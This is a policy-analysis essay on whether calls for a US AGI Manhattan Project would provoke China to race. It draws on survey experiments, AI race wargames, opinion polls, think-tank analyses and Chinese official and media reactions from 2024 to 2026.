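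These results suggest that careful wording may not make a call harmless. But a short survey prompt is weaker reassurance than inspections or a negotiated limit, so the experiments don't show that those would fail. People's views may also be hard to shift in the other direction. If a paragraph about trade can't make the United States seem less threatening, a paragraph about an advisory commission may not make it seem much more threatening.

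Hostile words do have some effect, though. In survey experiments with 4,181 people in the United States and China, Schweinberger found that the accusations of broken promises that accompanied the two countries' trade war affected attitudes toward trade cooperation. This is the nearest published test of a public call, but the accusations were about past cooperation failing, whereas Chinese readers learned from the commission's recommendation what Americans might do next.

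Quek has also studied how governments can back down while claiming victory. A University of Hong Kong summary of his work describes an experiment during the trade war in which such claims reduced the public backlash against the Chinese government for de-escalating. When Americans also claimed victory, they could undermine the Chinese government's effort, even if the United States was backing down. American officials' words can therefore make restraint more awkward for Beijing without changing what anyone there believes about American plans. A boast about winning the AGI race might have the same effect, although nobody has tested this.

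All of these respondents were members of the public, and Chinese leaders don't need the public's approval to fund a laboratory. Leaders also decide in groups, with advisers. In another experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. If Chinese leaders and their advisers behave similarly, they would have thought the Americans were determined before November 2024, and the commission's report would have changed their view less than an ordinary reader's.

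A study of calls for a crash program could narrow the gap between publics and governments by examining both, as Myrick and Wang did in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*. They used a survey experiment in China to test how news of American polarization affects opinions on Chinese foreign policy, then examined how rival governments had responded to an episode of extreme partisanship in the United States.

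### Acting out a race

Unlike survey respondents, players in simulation games have to make decisions and deal with the responses. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports lessons from 43 runs of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team invents up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep its decisions secret afterwards. A facilitator then works out what happens. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

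In most games the companies advanced faster than the governments could plan for. Governments tended to make policy after a problem had appeared, and even their forward-looking policies often did too little. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that AI races were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Governments and companies often reached international agreements, but whether these would hold was a recurring problem. Unexpected crises could also dramatically change the course of a race.

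The records are too incomplete for a reliable count of how often players nationalized a company. Facilitators filled in the standard report for only 17 of the 43 games, and the conclusions come from the recollections and notes of three facilitators who had also helped design the game. The facilitators had to decide on the spot what happened when a government nationalized a company or when a team built an advanced system that might be unsafe, and they didn't all decide the same way.

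The rules also build in a race, because the designers wanted to simulate competition for advanced AI and arranged the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early. The fact that players race is therefore poor evidence that a call for an AGI Manhattan Project would make real governments race. It is more interesting that players kept making agreements anyway, as one would expect if many of them preferred mutual restraint.

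But these players may have been unusually inclined toward restraint. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. In at least 25 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. That background gave them knowledge that most survey respondents lack, but it probably also made them more likely than defense officials to see losing control of AI as the main danger.

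They were also mostly Westerners. The researchers list 21 games in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, plus eight held entirely online. A British graduate student playing the Chinese government has to guess what Beijing would do, and may assume it would act like a Western government. Abbe wrote the monograph partly to help American officials avoid this error, called mirror imaging. A game can hide the error, because the other players respond to the imagined China as if it were real.

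Newer exercises at RAND come closer to the question, although they test how American officials might respond to a Chinese program rather than the reverse. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players acting as senior American officials learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for direct support.

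The players questioned both claims. They argued about whether China's timetable was realistic, what was holding American companies back, and what harm would follow if China got there first. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for ways to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. These measures resemble the beginnings of a matching program, with the government supporting private companies.

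Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. If Chinese advisers reason similarly, the claims about AGI in a call for a Manhattan Project may matter more than what the call reveals about American plans.

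The exercise can't show how much China's program contributed to the American response. All six runs used the same crisis, so there were no games without a Chinese program for comparison. In the second turn, a player might also have wanted to support a company on the verge of AGI whatever China was doing. And the players learned of a secret decision that the Chinese leadership had already made, which is far stronger evidence of intent than a public recommendation from an advisory body.

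The number of players was also small. Girven, a RAND researcher, wrote that his team had run 52 sessions across nine AGI crisis scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spending more than 1,400 player-hours in them. If each session lasted two hours, it would have had about 13 players, and six runs of Two Moonshots would have involved roughly 80 people. That is enough to learn which arguments persuade experienced people, but too few to estimate how a government would choose. The exercise CNAS recommended, on stopping a Chinese AGI, would again have Americans responding to China. There is no exercise in which people who know the Chinese system respond to an American call.

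### What people say about the race

Opinion surveys have much larger samples, but they measure attitudes at one moment and can't show what caused them. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72% of 2,000 American adults rated the importance of the US leading the world in AI at six or more out of ten, and 37% gave it a ten. Their ratings of how concerned they would be if China led were almost identical.

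Many Americans think that China already does. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported these answers on which country was more advanced:

| Which country is more advanced in AI? | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36% | 30% | 43% |
| United States | 12% | 17% | 9% |

Another 18% of all adults thought the two countries were level, and 33% weren't sure. In the same Pew Research Center survey, 22% said American leadership in AI was not too important or not important at all.

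People who believe that China is ahead also don't necessarily see it as an enemy. In May 2026 American Compass, a conservative advocacy group, asked 1,000 Americans whether China was an adversary, a rival, a potential partner or an ally. Among Republicans, the share who chose adversary or rival was 62 percentage points higher than the share who chose potential partner or ally. Among Democrats the gap was 24 points, although Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that China leads in AI. A call that relies on fear of falling behind could therefore appeal to people who feel little hostility toward China. A Chinese analyst might still interpret their support for such a program as hostility.

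Chinese public opinion of the United States is mixed, which is consistent with a trust dilemma. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, based on surveys run with Emory University, reports that the Chinese public sees the United States as a threat to national security but also as a country with which China could cooperate. The first survey had 1,428 respondents in the summer of 2025, and the second had 2,506 between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. The results concern the United States in general, so they do not show whether people would want China to answer an American crash program with its own.

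By chance, the second survey was under way when Trump signed the Genesis Mission order on 24 November 2025. Comparing answers from before and after that date would crudely test whether a president's talk of a new Manhattan Project made the United States look more threatening. But it would test the effect of a presidential order and its publicity, and other news that week could distort the result.

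### An experiment on the call itself

Lin and Ralston (2026) asked which diplomatic signals from China might make Americans feel less threatened. An experiment on calls for a crash program would need to do roughly the reverse and test which American signals make Chinese respondents feel more threatened. Researchers could give everyone in a Chinese sample the same description of American models and data centers, so that all had the same information about what American companies were building, and then randomly assign them to four groups. The first group would read nothing more. The second would read that an advisory commission had recommended a crash program, and the third would read the same proposal as a presidential order. The fourth would read the commission's recommendation with the added condition that the United States would drop the program if China accepted inspections and did the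 same.

Afterwards, everyone would estimate the chance that the United States was racing to superintelligence and say how bad it would be for China to come second. They would also say whether China should spend more on its own program, sabotage the American one or seek an agreement. Comparing the groups' answers to the first question would give a measured value for the number assumed in the worked example. If people who read nothing more put the chance of an American race at 25% on average, and those who read the recommendation put it at 29%, the second group would be treating the recommendation as about 1.2 times as likely to come from a hostile government as from a peaceful one.

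The study would need about 2,450 people, or about 610 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The Carter Center's second survey had about as many participants, so the study would be affordable.

Nobody could recruit 2,450 Chinese officials. With 50 in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points, meaning officials treated the call as nearly twice as likely to come from a hostile government. Detecting a difference that large would still be useful, because in the worked example a leader who started at 25% begins to race when the ratio passes 1.5. But officials might repeat the government's position rather than give their own, and researchers who interviewed them right after they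 read the recommendation would not learn whether it still mattered months later, when ministries drew up their budgets.

A game could test decisions more directly. Former Chinese officials and scholars would play Beijing, and the American team would publicly call for a crash program in half the games and stay silent in the other half. But each game would yield only one Chinese decision about whether to start a matching program. Even with 43 games, the number Intelligence Rising's facilitators drew on, researchers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as China starting a program in 70% of games instead of 30%.

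## The reply that the race exists anyway

Many people who favor a crash program would not be swayed by the result of such an experiment. They say the United States and China were already racing, so one more recommendation to Congress changes little. Some argue that Beijing chose to compete long before 2024, and others that AI companies will race whatever governments say. Some think China would feel no safer if American advocates kept quiet. Leopold Aschenbrenner went further and argued that the United States could widen its lead by racing hard, which would give it time to make the technology safe.

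Beijing's ambitions and the companies' spending are evidence about whether a race exists, and the argument about buying time is about what a program would do. Only the argument about silence is directly about the effect of calling for a program.

### What Beijing wanted before 2024

Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters when its 2024 report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI warned about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

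In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for the country to reach world-leading levels in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research into the technology industry's use of the China threat, American fears of losing an AI race began with that plan. In a briefing translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, the speaker told senior Chinese officials that securing the benefits of AI was strategically important if China was to become a global power in science and technology. He cited a 2018 letter in which Xi Jinping had praised AI for what it could do for the economy, public services and the running of cities.

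So Beijing had chosen to compete in AI seven years before the commission's report, but as an industry. The 2017 plan aimed for an AI sector worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which the journalist Garrison Lovely considered only slightly more ambitious than ordinary market forecasts. A government that expected AGI by then would presumably have set a much larger target.

Some prominent people in China did want AGI. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed that China treat AGI as a new "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state program that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* quotes him comparing AGI's influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology. Zhu made the proposal as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative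 Conference, an advisory body that meets every March. It was in effect a call for a crash program, 20 months before the American one. At the next year's meeting he spoke of winning "this crucial technological race", according to the state-run Global Times, and said the key was to train talented people.

Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the voice-recognition company iFlytek and a member of the legislature, submitted a motion in March 2024 for a national AGI plan. Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024) reported that he wanted the state to narrow the gap with the United States in general AI platforms and to strengthen industrial uses of AI. He also called AGI a must-win in the two countries' rivalry. iFlytek is partly state-owned and would probably have gained from such a plan, much as American AI companies would gain from the commission's contracts.

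Chinese institutions had been working on what they called AGI for longer. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a platform that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced in May 2021. They presented it as a basis for AGI that China could control independently, though their immediate aim was to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. In November 2022, a new Peking University institute in the same zone set out to build a large simulator of society, with Wuhan as its test bed.

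English translations can make these projects sound closer to the commission's goal than they were. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and CSET's translation of a speech Zhu gave in January 2025, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, uses that wording. Zhu objected to concentrating on large language models and wanted China to try several approaches at once, including modeling human cognition.

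Zhu's proposal, like the commission's, is weak evidence of government policy, because he belonged to an advisory body and couldn't commit his government to anything. An American who cites it as proof that China was racing should expect Chinese analysts to cite the commission's recommendation as proof that the United States was.

Before the American calls, Chinese policy seems to have favored applications of AI. In 2024 the government promoted an "AI+ Initiative", and ChinaTalk's *Two Sessions on AI* reports the view that one of the initiative's main goals was to turn advances in AI into productivity in the real economy. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company Qihoo 360, acknowledged that China needed time to catch up with the United States in general-purpose models and thought it should focus on finding uses for AI. ChinaTalk treats Liu, who pushed for AGI, as an exception.

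Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI strategy, made a broader version of this case in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step toward it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and mainly wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports.

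Lovely had found almost no evidence in the commission's own report that China was racing to build AGI. By his account, the 793-page report mentioned AGI only a few times, always in passages that recommended an American program. Nothing in it supported Helberg's statement to Reuters. Lovely also caught elementary mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, which is a company, as a "closed model". These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew much about AI had checked the text, but they aren't evidence about what China was doing.

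Lovely didn't claim to have shown that China wasn't rushing toward AGI, but he thought the commission's failure to produce evidence of a Chinese race was fairly convincing evidence against one, since studying China is its job. That inference is reasonable but not very strong. The commissioners may not have looked hard, because Kuiken had urged them to assume that China could surprise them. They can also put sensitive material in a classified annex, as they did in 2025. Lovely's use of the 2017 plan is limited too, because the plan can't show what Chinese leaders privately thought after the release of ChatGPT.

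### The race between companies

American companies were certainly racing by 2024 and didn't need a commission's encouragement. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh noted in 2018 that industry research groups were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

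Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Some of this pays for ordinary cloud computing and other things that have little to do with AGI, but the total is about 24 times what the entire Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

This spending is strong evidence that a race exists, but most of the companies trying to reach AGI first are American. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the AGI race "is between predominantly US-headquartered companies". OpenAI and Google would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry. Their rivalry gives Chinese leaders reason to worry, but it doesn't show that they have decided to join the race.

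The claim that the companies will race whatever governments say also goes too far. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the companies have used the threat of Chinese AGI to ask for energy infrastructure, the removal of state regulations and access to copyrighted data. The companies evidently think policy affects their speed. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down.

Several researchers argue that the companies helped create the belief in a race with China. Transformer gives an early example from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists later cases in which the same argument was used against a federal data protection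 law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill.

Defense contractors used the same argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

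Wang and Eric Schmidt both took part in this campaign before warning against an AGI Manhattan Project. In 2021 the national commission that Schmidt chaired recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, about six weeks before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Both men could answer that wanting to stay competitive is different from wanting a monopoly, but a Chinese official who saw only the headline would have trouble telling which of the two Wang wanted.

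Some evidence suggests that these arguments work in Washington. The investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes AI safety regulation, has said that policymakers favored regulation until he brought up China, then agreed that American companies had to win. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China so much because it is effective. In a review of academic and policy writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks put less weight on commerce. They found that the idea came largely from officials and policy experts who saw AI as essential to national security, although critics in the same literature say that it also serves technology firms and defense contractors.

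The publications on corporate influence are less independent of each other than their number suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote "The Most Dangerous Fiction", co-wrote the Wire China article, and worked with Hashim, Transformer's editor, on the study behind Transformer's account. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also quotes him to support its claim that American actors built the race narrative. Separately, companies that profit from fear of China may still be describing the country accurately.

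But this research does suggest that the calls could intensify a race even if Beijing ignores them. Talk of a Chinese threat could lead Washington to spend more or impose new restrictions, and China could respond to those measures.

### Whether silence would reassure China

Aschenbrenner warned that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI. If he was right, American advocates could at best delay this by keeping quiet. Chinese leaders can follow the technology's progress themselves, and by 2024 they had other reasons to distrust the United States.

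The most important was American chip policy. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes the two years of measures that followed, which aimed to cut Chinese companies off from the best AI processors and hold back China's own chipmakers. Transformer attributes the policy partly to concern about AGI, though officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, a month after the first controls.

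Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which the United States resorts to increasingly aggressive controls and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. In this account, the escalation doesn't depend on anyone reading a commission's report. The controls were also stronger evidence of American intent than any recommendation could be, because they cost American chipmakers sales in an important market. By late 2024 a Chinese official could reasonably conclude from them that Washington wanted to hold back Chinese AI.

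That official would have had more trouble working out what the Americans wanted for themselves. A government might restrict chips to keep them out of weapons and surveillance systems without planning to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Washington has since repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a government that believes it is in a race. A public recommendation to race to AGI gives Chinese analysts a simpler explanation of American aims than the chip policy does.

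Calls for an AGI Manhattan Project could alarm Chinese leaders even if the absence of such calls wouldn't reassure them. The chip controls may have already led them to think that the US was likely to race to AGI, but a call for a Manhattan Project could make them more certain.

### Whether a national project would buy time

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to develop AGI faster. He argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because a country well ahead of its rivals could give up part of its lead to work on safety when AI systems were improving fastest. He thought Washington could also use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

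Two weeks after the commission's report, the research group Forethought examined a version of this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper on what would happen if the West merged its AGI projects into one. The merged project could pool its members' computing power and might advance faster. With a bigger lead, the United States would have less reason to rush later, so speeding up now could reduce racing when haste is most dangerous.

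But this works only if China doesn't speed up by as much. The months in this table are invented to show how the lead could change:

| | Months until the US has superintelligence | Months until China does | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No national project | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Merged project, no Chinese response | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Merged project, China saves 6 months | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Merged project, China saves 9 months | 18 | 27 | 9 |
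| Call but no project, China saves 6 months | 24 | 30 | 6 |

If both countries save six months, the American lead is unchanged and everyone has that much less time to work out how to control the technology. If only China acts on the call, the six months it saves would halve the American lead.

Forethought gave several reasons why the lead might not grow. China could merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. An American project would probably be more bureaucratic than separate companies and might innovate less. China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Better security would make the project's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) harder to steal, but China would also try harder to steal them. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would struggle to pause it at the crucial moment, even with a large lead.

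Forethought's best guess was that merging US AGI projects into one would intensify the race with China. It also judged the merger probably harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project. It called the analysis a rough research note and its conclusion very uncertain, but warned readers against being very confident that centralizing would be good. The race might ease if China lacked the computing power to respond or if the United States merged its projects unusually well. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest if chip controls work, since China would struggle to match an American acceleration without enough chips.

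The commission's program would probably speed up AGI development less than the one Forethought considered, because it would pay several companies under separate contracts and their computing power could remain divided. China might still see the same hostile purpose in it and respond just as strongly, which would make the commission's version the worse choice.

A merger could, however, reduce the race among American companies. Forethought expected less racing in the West under a single project, although teams within it might still compete, and regulating several companies could achieve some of the same effect. Forethought also noted that competition has benefits, because rivals scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Someone who thinks the real race is between companies thus has a reason to favor a national project, but that reason doesn't depend on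 beating China, so advocates wouldn't need to talk about doing so.

Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on what both governments do once the United States has a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he seems to assume China won't start a preventive war before the Americans succeed, and that Washington can afterwards either intimidate Beijing into accepting a safety regime or disarm it without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that the American government will want to use its lead to improve safety. The Trump administration has said it intends to dominate AI but, in the paper's view, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is slight evidence to the contrary.

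Dario Amodei saw a more cautious use for the lead, arguing in September 2026 that democracies could slow AI development, but only by as long as American companies were ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States couldn't simply stop while China continued, but warned that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cited a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed that American companies were nearing AGI. In that case, a larger lead would give the Americans more time for safety only if China didn't intervene before they could use it.

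### What a call could still add

A race that already exists can still speed up. The United States had a missile program before Khrushchev began to boast, and his boasts helped enlarge it. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a 2026 collection of essays from Cambridge University, whose contributors warn that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold.

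To prove that a call adds nothing, defenders of the reply would have to show either that Chinese leaders had already made up their minds about American intentions and the importance of AGI, and so learned nothing from the call, or that racing was their best choice whatever the Americans did. Even the second would show only that the call didn't change their decision to race, because in the worked game a government that would race anyway can still race harder.

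A call for an AGI Manhattan Project would have much less effect on leaders who already expected a race. The kind of call that raised the leaders' estimate of the chance of an American race from 25% to 40% in the worked example would raise a 90% estimate only to about 95%. The chip controls probably brought Chinese leaders closer to that level of certainty that the United States was hostile to their AI industry, but they are less likely to have settled how much AGI mattered. If most advisers still doubted in 2025 that AGI was imminent, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported, the leadership could still change its mind, and an American commission's recommendation of an AGI Manhattan Project might have helped to change it. Skeptical advisers might equally have dismissed the recommendation as American hype.

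The proposals by Zhu and Liu offer a rough test of whether racing was China's best choice whatever the United States did. The Chinese government had a domestic call for a crash program from March 2023 and a motion for a national AGI plan a year later. If its leaders already wanted to race, they could have acted on these proposals, but there is no public sign that they did before the commission reported in November 2024. They might have started a program in secret, or wanted one and lacked the chips. Katzke and Futerman would expect a government that understood superintelligence to prefer mutual restraint, which could also explain the inaction. But given what Chinese advisers reportedly believed, the leaders more likely didn't expect AGI soon enough to justify the expense. In that case, American companies' progress could change their minds, with or without a call from the commission.

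## What Chinese officials, media and scholars said

Within nine days of the commission's call for a crash program, Chinese state media had reported it. It is less clear whether the call alarmed people in China. The first articles treated it as another sign that the United States wanted to stay ahead. When senior Chinese officials discussed the dangers of American AI in 2026, they talked about particular models and technology controls, and apparently not about an AGI Manhattan Project.

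### The first reactions

In *US report on China slammed* (2024), published on 28 November in the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily, Xu and Yang quoted the AGI recommendation and presented it as a new form of pressure on China. They gave far more space to a proposal to revoke China's permanent normal trade relations, the status that entitles Chinese goods to ordinary American tariffs. Without that status, they warned, those goods could face a baseline tariff of at least 35%.

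The only person who commented on the AGI proposal was an American, Anthony Moretti, who teaches communication at a university in Pennsylvania. He said that Washington treated almost all Chinese technology as a threat, which made cooperation impossible, and then talked about data collection. Xu and Yang also spoke to Yang Nan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, but used only Yang Nan's remarks about trade and inflation.

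The editors' main theme was American weakness. Moretti thought the report made the United States look defensive, as though it sensed that China kept advancing despite every obstacle. If the editors had feared a permanent American advantage, they would probably have chosen a different theme, although editors at a state newspaper have other reasons to portray Washington as weak.

A month later, *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024), an opinion article in Global Times, gave a fuller response. Its author, who works at the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a research institute under China's industry ministry, wrote that the American plan aimed first to preserve technological dominance and second to promote economic growth. The author expected Washington to spend much more on AI research, but admitted that the plan's prospects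 were unclear.

The author, a specialist, also mistook an advisory body's view for official policy, as Jervis might have expected. The author wrote that the United States had made AI "a cornerstone of national strategy" through this initiative, but the commission had only recommended it. A month earlier, Xu and Yang had correctly described the commission as an independent body of 12 congressional appointees that sends proposals to Congress, so Chinese readers already had access to an accurate account.

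The CCID author's advice comes closest to the response that critics of a crash program predict. The author called the plan a "call to action for other nations" to put technological innovation first, and argued that governments must concentrate people, materials and money on major technical challenges. The Communist Party has long claimed this ability as a strength of its system, so the author was using an American proposal to support an established Chinese argument. This is a small example of the slower effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument suggests, in which race rhetoric abroad gives people at home another reason to ask for money.

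But the article doesn't propose a Chinese AGI program or mention war, sabotage or a strategic monopoly. The author expected AGI to improve production and decision-making and to help industries such as cloud computing. In the worked example, a call for an AGI Manhattan Project can make a rival race by convincing its leaders that coming second would be a disaster. The author seems to have concluded that China would lose some growth and market share by coming second, which would justify a bigger research budget but hardly a crash program.

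Between the two articles, the foreign ministry responded forcefully to a report on China's military from the Pentagon, which commands forces and can act on what it writes. Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. irresponsible report on military, security developments* (2024) quotes the spokesman Lin Jian, who said on 19 December that the report was biased and served to justify American military supremacy. Xu and Yang quoted no Chinese official about the commission's report. This contrast is only a hint that Beijing took the commission less seriously, since the ministry may have commented on the commission's report at a daily briefing.

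### How much weight Beijing gives the commission

Chinese media have since treated the commission as a predictable opponent. After its next annual report, Global Times' *USCC's Arrogant Report Lacks Ability to Understand China and the World* (2025) accused the commissioners of seeing China's normal development as a security threat. The newspaper quoted a commentator who called the report highly politicized and its conclusions predetermined.

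In August 2026 the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha) described the commission as hawkish and accused it of hyping Chinese data policy. It also reported that Michael Kuiken had led a commission delegation to China in late July, the first such visit in seven years. Kuiken complained of a cold reception and said the Chinese side had not arranged many of the meetings he wanted. The site's writers called his complaint baffling.

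Kuiken was the commissioner who had proposed the AGI program. The article discusses AI competition, names him and criticizes his commission, but does not mention his proposal. This is some evidence that the 2024 call had left little impression, though the article is short and relies heavily on a Reuters report about something else.

The cold reception is also hard to interpret, because the commissioners had recommended higher tariffs, tighter limits on biotechnology and closer scrutiny of Chinese supply chains. Any of these could explain why Chinese officials didn't want to meet them. Denis Simon, an analyst who has long studied Chinese technology, told reporters that China regards the commission as "a policy actor, not a neutral fact-finding body". He said that letting technology executives talk frankly to the commissioners would carry risks for Beijing and bring it little strategic benefit.

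Simon describes Beijing's view from outside, but if he is right, his account has two opposite implications for the AGI call. First, Chinese officials would learn little from the call about the president's intentions. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the commission would recommend a race under a hostile American government and an 80% chance under a peaceful one. The recommendation would then raise the analyst's estimate of the chance of an American race from 25% to only about 27%, well below the one-third at which leaders in the worked example start to race.

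On the other hand, Chinese officials who have seen earlier recommendations become American restrictions could treat a new one as an early warning. They would then watch how Congress responded, and Congress took no visible action on this one. If they were alarmed, the alarm should have faded during 2025, at least until the Trump administration began making its own comparisons to the Manhattan Project.

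### What officials said in 2026

Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. He also called for joint opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others. Wall Street Journal reporters, in an article carried by Mint (2026), interpreted this call as a veiled criticism of American controls on chip exports.

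Xi did not mention the controls in the quoted passage, but that interpretation fits the way state media repeated his point. Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026) objected to using national security "as a blanket justification to reject AI cooperation". This objection is more likely aimed at refusals to sell chips or share research than at a crash program to build AGI, which a government could pursue without refusing either. Still, Xi's remark about one country's security coming before that of others comes close to defining the security dilemma, and it could also apply to an American bid for superintelligence.

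Two months later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article on AI in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes it as one of the clearest accounts so far of how Beijing assesses AI's dangers. Chen feared that hostile forces would use fake videos, automated accounts and AI-written rumors to turn Chinese people against each other. He also warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state and commercial secrets and find weaknesses in computer systems.

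Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that China's spy chief cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats to cybersecurity. Mint adds that Beijing had reacted with alarm when Anthropic released Mythos, and had pressed Chinese companies to match it. Both systems already existed, and Chinese officials, like Soviet officials in the 1980s, seem to react most readily to what Americans have built.

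Chen discussed American policy in general terms, warning that countries with an advantage in AI might invoke national security to impose technology controls, monopolize industry standards and keep their AI closed to others. Xi had made the same complaint. Bloomberg, Infobae and Mint do not report any mention in the article of American calls for a crash program. Bloomberg notes that Chen ignored the appeals to slow down that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had made that weekend.

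Much of Chen's article called for tighter Communist Party control over AI and closer government supervision at home, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) emphasizes that request. David Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official writing, summarizes the ministry's particular fear that networks of AI accounts could produce convincing, human-sounding opinions cheaply enough to endanger the party's rule. A security minister has an interest in describing threats that call for more security, so the article may overstate how frightened the leadership is. But it suggests that officials who wanted to justify stricter control of AI found American models more useful as evidence than American talk of an AGI Manhattan Project.

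The day after Chen's article appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman responded to an American call to slow down. Mint reports that he dismissed such appeals as "fearmongering" and as part of a Cold War strategy to hobble a rival. He had grounds for suspicion, since Dario Amodei had just written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and that the United States should keep its chip controls. Even so, the CCID author had seen a call to speed up as a bid for dominance, and the spokesman's similar suspicion of a call to slow down complicates the claim that calls for a race are what make the United States look hostile.

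The table shows which of these statements cite an American call for a crash program and which cite technology controls.

| Statement | Cites a call for a crash program? | Cites technology controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Yang, November 2024 | Yes, briefly | Yes |
| Global Times opinion article, December 2024 | Yes, its main subject | No |
| Xi Jinping, July 2026 | Not in the quoted passage | Indirectly |
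| 观察者网, August 2026 | No | No |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Not in press accounts | Yes, in general terms |
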